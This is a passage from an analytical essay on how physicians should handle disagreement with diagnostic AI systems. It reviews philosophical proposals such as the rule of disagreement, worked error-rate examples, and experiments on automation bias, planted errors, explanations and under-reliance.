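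Funer adds that a patient can ask a physician why she recommends something and judge whether the reasons make sense, even without following the medical detail. Nobody can question an opaque output in this way. If the output contradicts the physician and she still disagrees after checking again, Funer sees a stalemate between her reasons and the algorithm's record of accuracy. If she adopts the output anyway, she gives up her authority on the question, and Funer concludes that she can't bear responsibility for the recommendation. Funer also argues that she shouldn't pass the choice to the patient, who is even less able to make it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* agrees that patients can't reasonably be asked to choose between rival authorities when they can't assess either.

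Funer's conclusion about responsibility is too strong. Physicians take responsibility every day for acting on laboratory tests whose workings they couldn't explain. The radiologist in the head CT case can tell the patient that the flag raised the chance of a bleed to about one in three, and that sending her home with a bleed would be far worse than keeping her overnight unnecessarily. The radiologist can take responsibility for a decision made on those grounds. The radiologist can't explain why the software marked the scan, but this hardly matters for a night in hospital. Such an explanation would matter a great deal to a woman deciding whether to have both breasts removed.

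Funer proposes that the more far-reaching the decision, the more insight physicians should have into how the system reached its output, and that opaque systems are acceptable for narrowly medical questions. But wrong answers do the most harm in the gravest decisions, so if the opaque system is more accurate, refusing to use it there could hurt the patients the rule is meant to protect.

Another weakness, which Pozzi and colleagues point out, is that the rules don't specify when to override. One international guideline calls for a way to overrule AI predictions "when necessary" but leaves the user to decide when that is. A physician who dislikes algorithms could ignore a good one and still comply. To show that overriding a machine can hurt people, Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a person overrode a computerised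 safety system and five people were seriously injured. They chose this example because they found little documentation of harm to patients from overriding a correct AI system, which may mean that such harm is rare or that nobody looks for it.

Under Santoni de Sio's version of meaningful human control, a person should override a system whose output fails to reflect the moral reasons of the people it affects, for example because it conflicts with their values. This criterion would help Mary, who has a strong preference about her treatment, but not the radiologist, who needs to know whether a bright line is blood.

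### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel try to keep the benefits of an accurate system without leaving anyone to overrule it alone. They start with three ways physicians already use second opinions. A patient may ask another physician to check a diagnosis, or the physician may ask a colleague, often informally. Other second opinions are routine within an institution. In German breast cancer screening, a second expert automatically checks the first one's diagnosis, and for some cancers, specialists from several fields meet to agree on a diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel argue that in all three cases the second physician must take as much care as if the diagnosis were theirs alone, and so shares responsibility for it.

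If the second opinion matches the first, the physician in charge is justified in going ahead. If it doesn't, the burden of proof falls on the physician in charge, who may not dismiss a peer's opinion without justification. The two physicians can then discuss the case. One may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need more evidence. The final diagnosis includes an explanation of why it differs from one of the opinions.

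If a diagnostic system replaces the second physician, the burden of proof still falls on the physician in charge, since an accurate system's output is evidence that nobody should ignore. But the physician can no longer meet that burden through discussion, because the output comes without reasons and arguing won't change it. Kempt and Nagel consider tools that show which features of a case most influenced an output, and concede that these features come fairly close to reasons. They object that the physician has to interpret the features, and will do so with the same assumptions that led to the original diagnosis. Adjusting the system's settings until its answer seems sensible would be worse, because the system would then only confirm what the physician already thought.

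Kempt and Nagel also argue that a system's good record allows the physician to decide a disagreement in its favour but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Someone must still make the diagnosis and be able to give reasons for it, or nobody is responsible when it is wrong. They are responding to the argument that accuracy is enough. On that view, regulators can demand a high standard before certifying a system, and a physician who follows a certified system into an error is arguably less to blame. One precedent is that society already accepts drugs whose side effects nobody fully understands and compensates the people they harm.

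Kempt and Nagel's solution is the rule of disagreement, under which the physician in charge must get a second opinion from another physician if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts them. If the system agrees, it takes the place of the second physician and nobody needs to do anything more. Kempt and Nagel limit the rule to places where another physician is available. Elsewhere, they think the need for medical care outweighs the worry about responsibility.

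Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that we would not allow the physician to simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. They argue that an AI system can never bear responsibility for its diagnoses either.

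The analogy shows less than they want. Suppose the dead colleague was the hospital's best neuroradiologist and left a note reading "bleed along the falx". Sending the patient home just because the colleague can't elaborate would be reckless. The physician should treat the note as strong evidence, keep the patient in and look for more evidence, and can take full responsibility for doing so. Asking a third physician would certainly be sensible, but mainly because a third reading is informative rather than because the colleague can't share the blame.

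### Whether a second physician helps

The rule also assumes that physicians who give second opinions exchange reasons. Kempt and Nagel describe the physician's own request to a colleague as mostly informal, and a busy radiologist who calls across the room may get a one-word answer. If physicians may accept a trusted colleague's verdict without reasons, it is hard to see why they may not accept one from software with a better record. Defenders of the rule can reply that the colleague could have explained the verdict and would have had to if asked. That is a real difference, but it helps the patient only if somebody asks.

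Whether the rule leads to more correct diagnoses depends on how often the two physicians make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with independent errors, the system is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements and the physician in 80. On a yes-or-no question, the second physician must side with one of them. If the second physician is also right 80% of the time, independently of both, they will correctly settle 144 of the 180 and 64 of the 80. Adding the 720 cases in which the first physician and the system were both right gives 928 correct diagnoses, compared with 900 for always deferring to the system.

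But two physicians with similar training tend to miss the same things. Suppose the second physician corrects only half of the first one's 180 errors and confirms 90% of the 80 correct diagnoses. The total number of correct diagnoses is then 882, fewer than if the hospital had followed the system. To do better than deferring, the second physician would have to correct more than 60% of those errors. In Stockholm, the second readers found two thirds of the bleeds that the first readers had missed, so this is possible, though not guaranteed. The rule also requires 260 extra consultations. It saves work only if physicians disagree with the system less often than they now ask for second opinions.

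### When the physician and the system agree

Jongsma and Sand (2022) replied in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof should be symmetrical. Kempt and Nagel's rule requires physicians to justify a diagnosis only when the system contradicts it, but a physician and a system can also agree for different reasons and both be wrong. *Agree to disagree* adds that hospitals buy AI partly to detect abnormalities that physicians would miss, so disagreement will become more common as the software spreads.

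Pozzi and colleagues, who include both Jongsma and Sand, develop the point by objecting that the rule reduces the system to confirming diagnoses. They take the term "false confirmation" from Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), who think such confirmation is especially dangerous in medicine because it strengthens a mistaken belief. Pozzi and colleagues argue that examining only the disagreements is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether the physician or the system is right.

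However, physicians usually know in advance that they are more likely to be wrong when the algorithm disagrees with them. In the example with independent errors, the physician is wrong in 69% of the disagreements but in only 20 of the 740 agreements, or about 3%. A physician who has time to recheck one case should therefore choose a disagreement. The pattern was similar for real scans in Stockholm, where Aidoc and the first reader agreed that roughly 3,700 scans were normal, and only seven of those are known to have shown a bleed. Rereading them all to find those seven patients would take a great deal of work.

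So scrutinizing every case equally would be wasteful, but Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement justifies less confidence than it seems to. If the physician's and the system's errors overlap as in the earlier table, 60 of 820 agreed diagnoses (about 7%) are wrong. A physician who assumes the errors are independent will estimate the risk at less than half that. A hospital could guard against this by rereading a random sample of agreed cases, which would at least show how common false confirmation is. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement includes no such check.

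### Mistakes, malfunctions and meaningful disagreements

Kempt and Nagel soon revised their picture. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) start from the philosopher John Dewey's idea that conflict is useful because it makes people think. They separate conflicts by cause, using three patients whom a physician and a system both assess for breast cancer. For the first patient, the physician has copied down the wrong treatment history and the system has the right one. This is a mistake, and the physician should correct it. For the second, the system misreads the images and reports very late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. This is a malfunction, and the physician should ignore the output. For the third, the physician finds no cancer and the system finds an early one. They call this a meaningful disagreement, because neither has made an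 obvious error and the physician can see how the system might have reached its result.

In that third case, the physician decides. Kempt and colleagues grant physicians a "prerogative to be wrong", since only physicians can take responsibility. But physicians must have reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis, just as they would for rejecting a colleague's. Unlike the rule of disagreement, this allows a physician with good reasons to override the system without consulting anyone.

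The scheme is most useful at the start. Checking the patient's file and looking again at the images takes minutes and exposes many mistakes and malfunctions. After that, the physician often can't tell a malfunction from a meaningful disagreement, because that may depend on whether the system has made an error, which is what the physician is trying to find out. Requiring that the physician be able to see how the system reached its result does distinguish some products from others. A mark on the falx meets this requirement because any radiologist can see what might look like blood, but a sepsis score with no explanation doesn't.

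Language models make this condition easier to meet, but meeting it tells the physician less. Kempt and colleagues were writing about software that detects patterns without interpreting them, whereas a chatbot will give reasons and respond to objections. Its reasons may be false, as in the myasthenia gravis case, but the physician can at least check them. Its agreement after an objection is much weaker evidence, because if it gives way whenever a physician objects, its agreement doesn't show that the objection was right.

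Kempt and colleagues also separate responsibility from blame. Suppose two physicians make the same wrong diagnosis, and only one of them consulted a system, which agreed. Both are responsible, but Kempt and colleagues think the one who consulted the system deserves less blame because that physician used every available source. This is plausible, but it rewards physicians for agreeing with the system. They also warn that physicians may wait for the system's diagnosis and adopt it to avoid conflict, or may hesitate to propose rare diagnoses because the system could contradict them. If agreeing with the system protects physicians from blame, they have more reason to do both.

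### A small clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues reject an assumption that all of these positions share, that one side of the disagreement must prevail. They argue from an invented case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut. A CT scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. Untreated embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and the usual anticoagulants could make this patient bleed again. Guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

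The hospital has used an imaginary system called PE-TER for more than five years, and its recommendations have been about as good as the physicians'. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give nothing and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable and is worried about taking anticoagulants because of bad experiences with them.

If Dr Parker defers to PE-TER, she gives no weight to what the patient told her. If she overrides it, she loses whatever its recommendation could have added. Asking a colleague takes time, and the colleague might suggest a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves the clot. Pozzi and colleagues propose instead that she first work out what the disagreement is about, and they describe several possible sources of disagreement.

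Dr Parker and PE-TER may disagree because they are using different evidence. PE-TER may have relied mainly on the scan, while Dr Parker has seen and talked to the patient. They may also give different weight to the same evidence, such as the earlier bleeding, or judge risks against different baselines. Both recommendations might be cautious, with PE-TER's meant to prevent a dangerous clot and Dr Parker's a dangerous bleed. Values can also lead to disagreement, since patients may want to understand their condition as well as be cured, or may fear one outcome more than another for their own reasons.

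Two physicians can agree about a scan but choose different treatments, or choose the same treatment based on different evidence. Dr Parker agrees with PE-TER's finding of a clot, so she should tell the patient about it even if she decides not to treat it.

Once Dr Parker sees the disagreement this way, she has more options than deferring to the algorithm or overruling it. In Pozzi and colleagues' example, she reconsiders and prescribes a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. In other cases a physician might keep the diagnosis but revise the stage of the disease, repeat a test, gather more evidence, change a dose, postpone treatment or refer the patient to another specialist.

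This is an advance for treatment decisions, where there may be no single right answer. But a compromise isn't necessarily better. A short course exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding and may still undertreat the clot. Dr Parker should choose it only if its expected net benefit is greater than that of either other option, and PE-TER's disagreement doesn't establish that. The example also omits a question she could ask at once, which is whether the patients PE-TER uses for comparison resemble hers. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that those patients were stable and otherwise healthy, and that a full dose worked best for them. Her patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so the comparison is poor, and pointing this out might be enough to settle the matter in her favour.

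They also hold second opinions to a stricter standard than their own proposals. Delay is dangerous in pulmonary embolism, but repeating tests and referring the patient take longer than phoning a colleague. Dr Parker's patient is stable, so a short delay would probably do little harm.

### Ten minutes to decide

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard protocol for all disagreements, because the sources of disagreement are too varied and both sides may be wrong, or right for different reasons. They want physicians to consider the system's output in light of the context, the patient's condition and their own knowledge and confidence. In a separate statement, Pozzi and Jongsma ask how physicians should tell which disagreements need resolving, but leave the question open.

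A physician with ten minutes can get some guidance by asking quick questions about the source of the disagreement, such as whether the system had the old scan or whether the patient cares more about avoiding a bleed or a clot. If the disagreement is about evidence, the physician can look for information that only the physician or only the system had. If it is about values, more scans won't help, and the physician should talk to the patient. The action threshold partly answers Pozzi and Jongsma's question, since a disagreement that wouldn't change the next step can wait.

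Choosing a response is harder when the physician and the algorithm weigh the same evidence differently. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the more kinds of evidence a system uses, the harder it is for a physician to tell which of them mattered. The physician may therefore not know what the disagreement is about, and so can't choose the response that suits it. In the head CT case, suppose that there is no old scan, the patient has no strong preference and the radiologist has looked twice at the bright line, but the disagreement remains. Advice to consider the context isn't enough to decide whether to keep the patient in, but the radiologist can decide by comparing the estimated probability that the flag is correct with a threshold.

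The argument against a standard protocol also applies only to a single rule for every kind of disagreement, from a mark on a scan to a recommendation about cancer treatment. A hospital could still write a rule for one product and one question, such as what to do at night when the bleed detector flags a scan that the radiologist has read as normal. The evidence, the usual errors and the harm from each mistake vary much less among the cases such a rule covers, and a physician with a good reason could still depart from it. Without such a rule, a tired physician with ten minutes to decide may well act out of habit.

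## Experiments in which physicians receive advice that contradicts them

Experiments give some idea of those habits. In the standard design, a physician reads a written case and gives an answer, usually a diagnosis. The physician then sees the system's answer and can keep or change their own. Because the experimenters know the correct answer, they can tell which answer was right each time the two disagreed, which a physician on duty often can't. Other experiments show the system's answer from the start, so nobody knows what the physician would have answered without it.

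### Two measures of reliance

A physician's average accuracy before and after the advice reveals little about how they handled the disagreements. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with independent errors, only the system is right in 180 cases and only the physician in 80. One physician might keep all 80 of those right answers but accept just 60 of the system's 180 corrections. Another might accept 140 corrections but give up all 80 right answers. Both start with 800 right answers and finish with 860. If the hospital then switched to a worse system, the second physician would accept most of its mistakes, a risk that their average accuracy would not have revealed.

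Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that distinguish these physicians, and Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) use them in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the physician switched to the system's answer, counting only cases where the physician was at first wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the physician kept their own answer, counting only cases where that answer was right and the system was wrong. In the example, the cautious physician scores 33% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance, and the trusting one scores 78% and 0%. A physician who always chose the right answer in these disagreements would score 100% on both.

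Few studies report what happens when physicians receive advice that contradicts them. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, which found that over 95% used accuracy as the main measure.

### How often dermatologists changed their answers

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. After each answer, the physician saw the choice made by CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice and then gave a final answer. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's mistakes.

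The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

CORA was right in 171 of the cases that the physicians had got wrong, and they switched in 110 of them, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. It was wrong in 48 of the cases they had got right, and they kept their answer in 31, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. The other 17 were among the 23 cases in which physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the remaining six, CORA had chosen the same right answer as the physician, so bad advice can't explain the change.

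Everyone looked at each question twice, so some of the improvement might have come from the second look. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a similar weakness, since its 42 orthopaedic physicians worked through the same 40 cases twice in one day. In the CORA study the effect was probably small. All 110 corrections were switches to a right answer that CORA had given. In the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second look, although seeing another wrong answer may have hindered them.

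Chanda and colleagues fairly describe this behaviour as discriminating, because the physicians switched much more often when CORA was right than when it was wrong. But the two nearly equal rates apply to very different numbers of cases. The physicians could go wrong by overriding CORA in 171 cases and by deferring to it in only 48. They therefore lost 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by abandoning their own right answer. When they overrode CORA in these disagreements, they were right only about a third of the time (31 of 92), and by the test given earlier, overriding raises accuracy only if it is right more than half the time.

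If the physicians had always deferred to CORA, they would have given 644 right answers (87.5%) instead of 608. They had no easy way of knowing this, because nobody told them after any question whether CORA had been right.

### What citations do

The physicians' ratings of the cited passages turned out to be closely related to whether they switched.

| | Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept own answer |
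|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage rated supportive | 121 | 93 (76.9%) | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |
| No passage rated supportive | 50 | 17 (34.0%) | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |
| All | 171 | 110 (64.3%) | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |

Physicians were more than twice as likely to accept a correction when they thought a passage supported CORA's answer. But they also gave up right answers more often, in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they found no support.

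These last two groups are small, and a single decision moves either percentage by about four points. The plausible range is 17% to 53% for the 34.8% and 79% to 100% for the 92%. The ranges don't overlap, so there is very likely a real difference, but its size is uncertain. The experimenters also didn't control which answers came with good citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already half persuaded may have found support more readily. An instruction to judge the passage separately from the answer appeared above every rating, but it may not have worked. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would settle the matter by attaching supportive, merely relevant, contradictory or no sources to both right and wrong answers.

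The table also shows how useful citations were as evidence. Among these disagreements, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when the physician saw support for its answer and in 50 of 75 (67%) when they saw none. A lack of support was therefore a good reason for more doubt, but CORA was still twice as likely to be right as the physician. The physicians treated the lack of support as nearly decisive. They rejected 92% of CORA's wrong answers in this group, but also 33 of its 50 right ones. They ended up right in 40 of the 75 cases and would have been right in 50 if they had always deferred.

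Chanda and colleagues think the problem is that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that decides the question. A physician can check this by asking whether the passage would be just as relevant if their own answer were correct. If so, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should not change anyone's answer.

### Explanations of the system's reasoning

Before language models could give reasons, many researchers hoped that physicians would catch a system's mistakes with the help of image explanations, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested this idea on 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. The clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia,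 heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician assessed two cases without AI to establish a baseline, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions that the researchers had systematically biased.

Standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did little to prevent this, though they should have revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations may have failed because highlighting bone on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the prediction but not why. The clinician has to guess that the model is using low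 bone density as a sign of old age, and old age as a sign of disease.

A diagnosis with written reasoning ought to be easier to check than a bare one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published puzzle cases with scans. One group worked unaided. The others received GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked unaided. The gains from the bare diagnosis and the list were 5.0 and 2.5 points, both small enough to be due to chance.

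Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to recognise errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists repeated it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was sound. They repeated a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% when it came with no explanation, so the reasoning didn't help them to catch mistakes. It did make them more likely to accept correct diagnoses, which they did in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% without an explanation. The 94% came from cases where the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong. Perhaps the radiologists didn't read the reasoning closely or already knew the diagnosis.

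Part of the benefit also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced reasoning and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, while the top item on its list was right in 65%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant. Only four of the 20 cases tested how radiologists handled wrong advice that came with reasoning. The radiologists did not record their own diagnosis first, so their percentages include cases where they would have given the same answer anyway and aren't comparable with the two reliance measures.

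Other results are just as mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored an average of 79.9% with a plain AI prediction and 82.7% when explanations were added, though only 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased output from a language model eliminated much of the improvement physicians had gained from good output, and that further reasoning from the model did not restore it. A physician who disagrees with a system can reasonably check its explanation for factual errors, but a convincing explanation is much weaker evidence that the system is right than an error is that it is wrong.

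### Training and warnings

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that later appeared in *NEJM AI* (2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations, including the false suggestion in the myasthenia gravis case. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, describes the errors as subtle but recognisable to trained doctors.

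Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with planted errors averaged 73.3%, and the group without them averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Across all six cases, the first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group with planted errors and 90.5% in the other group. Viewing the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

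The gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation in one way, because three of the six recommendations were sound for everyone. If the harm was confined to the other three, the score on those fell by about 28 points. The gap overstates the effect in another way, because the comparison group had good advice on those same three cases. A physician who ignored every planted error would still have lacked that help, and might have scored below 84.9% for that reason alone. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues measured an unaided baseline, and biased predictions pushed clinicians well below it, so bad advice probably caused some of the gap in this trial.

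Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from being misled, but the trial does not show that training is useless either. As Bihorac points out, everyone took the course, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it.

A warning tied to the individual case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians who had AI training. Three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing the recommendation's likely accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

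The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion on the first model's answer. The trial can't show whether they improved because they became more sceptical in general or because the colours showed them where to look. There is also reason to expect the method to help less in practice, because researchers inserted these errors by hand and other models may detect such errors easily. When a language model makes an error on its own, models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake and show a green light.

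### Experience

Experience partly protects physicians from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

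In the study of rare blood diseases, good suggestions from a language model helped the less experienced physicians but not the specialists. Specialists make fewer errors for the system to correct and have no fewer right answers to lose, so switching just as readily is less likely to help them than to help beginners.

Physicians' opinions of AI seem to affect their diagnoses less than one would expect. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* describes an experiment in which a team at MIT and Regensburg University gave 138 radiologists and 127 less specialised physicians advice on chest X-rays, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, which looks like algorithm aversion. But accurate advice improved their diagnoses regardless of where they thought it came from. When the advice was inaccurate, 27% of the radiologists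 and 41% of the others gave a wrong diagnosis, though some of them would no doubt have been wrong without any advice.

### Giving the system too little weight

Experiments that plant errors in a system's advice are good at detecting physicians who trust the system too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used an AI's actual predictions and found that physicians trusted it too little. The study dates from 2023 and was most recently revised in August 2026.

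The researchers had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and report the probability of each abnormality on a sliding scale. The radiologists worked with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history, which the AI never received. Some read the same patients' X-rays under every condition, at least two weeks apart. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so accuracy here means agreement with experts.

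By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

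log odds after = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log odds before

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1. The best estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. In the head CT case, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 should raise an estimate of 5% to 32%. A radiologist with these weights would raise it only to about 12%.

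The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen. The first mistake, adjusting too little in the right direction, would waste some of the AI's information but would not make anyone less accurate. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of an abnormality at 50%, and the AI outputs 30%. The AI has processed the same shadow, so if scans that look this suspicious to a radiologist usually get a higher number than 30%, the output is evidence against the abnormality, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who treated the prediction as independent would take 30% as evidence for the abnormality if only 10% of patients have it.

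The radiologists tended to do the reverse. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them to make the best use of both sources. AI help made them more accurate when they had been unsure or when the AI put the probability near zero. It made them less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was there or when the AI's prediction was middling. The gains and losses cancelled out, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

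Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. For a radiologist who can't choose how cases are assigned, the pattern implies that an AI prediction close to zero deserves more weight than most radiologists give it, and that a mid-range prediction is a poor reason to give up a confident reading.

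These findings are consistent with those about planted errors. A physician who moves part of the way towards every piece of advice, good or bad, will seem gullible in an experiment with planted errors and stubborn in one with an accurate system. The dermatologists who worked with CORA showed both faults in a single session.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the system

Physicians might learn when to distrust a system if they could see how patients fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 hardly sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because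 the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. They rated it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

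In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

Some of this may come from physicians misunderstanding the scale. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered, so physicians may have reported that share instead of the difference. But this doesn't explain why the same physicians rated the other group nearly 20 points lower, when treated patients recovered equally often in both groups. The label seems to have influenced their ratings more than the outcomes they saw.

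Physicians who followed the label also saw less evidence against it. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, which left only about three untreated, far too few to judge what the drug added. A radiologist who always admits flagged patients and always sends the others home has a similar problem, because the radiologist does not see what happens to the patients sent home.

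Vinas and colleagues concede that trusting the label may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. They had no opinion of their own that the AI could contradict, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a physician with a firm diagnosis would respond. The experiments do suggest that physicians may not discover an AI's faults just by working with it, particularly because real outcomes arrive weeks late or not at all. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI unreliable followed its labels about as much as those who trusted it. A hospital that wants to know when an AI is wrong needs to count the AI's errors systematically.

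### Planted errors and forced choices

The benefit or harm that an experiment finds depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, whereas half of the recommendations in the error groups of both Pakistani trials were deliberately wrong. Suppose that the dermatologists had kept their accuracy of 70.8% and both their reliance rates, but that half of CORA's answers had been wrong, independently of their own. In 1,000 cases, only CORA would have been right in 146 and only the dermatologists in 354. By switching to CORA's answers, the dermatologists would have gained about 94 right answers and lost about 125. Their accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points instead of rising by 12, as it did in the experiment.

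These trials measure how physicians respond to wrong advice. They don't estimate the harm in ordinary use, because a hospital is unlikely to buy a system that is wrong half the time. For rare findings, though, advice that contradicts the physician is often wrong even in ordinary use. In Stockholm, more than half of the Aidoc flags that contradicted a normal reading were false, even though the product was right about nearly all scans. The experiments don't reproduce the long run of uneventful scans between flags, which might make a radiologist either careless or impatient with the next flag.

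Nearly all the cases were also on paper or on a screen. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases, and instead tests spoken consultations in which the AI's suggestions arrive while the physician is still asking questions. In a written case, everything known about the patient is on the page, and the system has usually received the same page. The physician therefore almost never has the best reason for overriding the system, which is knowing a decisive fact that it lacks. This makes deferring look better than it would on a ward, at least for physicians who know something the system doesn't.

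Physicians in these experiments usually can't order a test or ask a colleague either. Chanda and colleagues told participants not to consult anyone or look anything up. Qazi's participants could use reference works but couldn't examine the patient again. In practice, a dermatologist who doubts both their own answer and the machine's can take a biopsy. Dermatologists in the CORA study had to pick one of the options, and a wrong pick counted as misplaced trust in the machine or misplaced confidence in their own answer, when it may have been neither.

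## Experiments on who answers first and whether the system sees the physician's answer

The dermatologists who worked with CORA had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's. Outside an experiment, physicians can often choose the order. A radiologist can read a scan before or after looking at the detector's marks. A physician who consults a chatbot can type in only the facts of the case or add the diagnosis they suspect.

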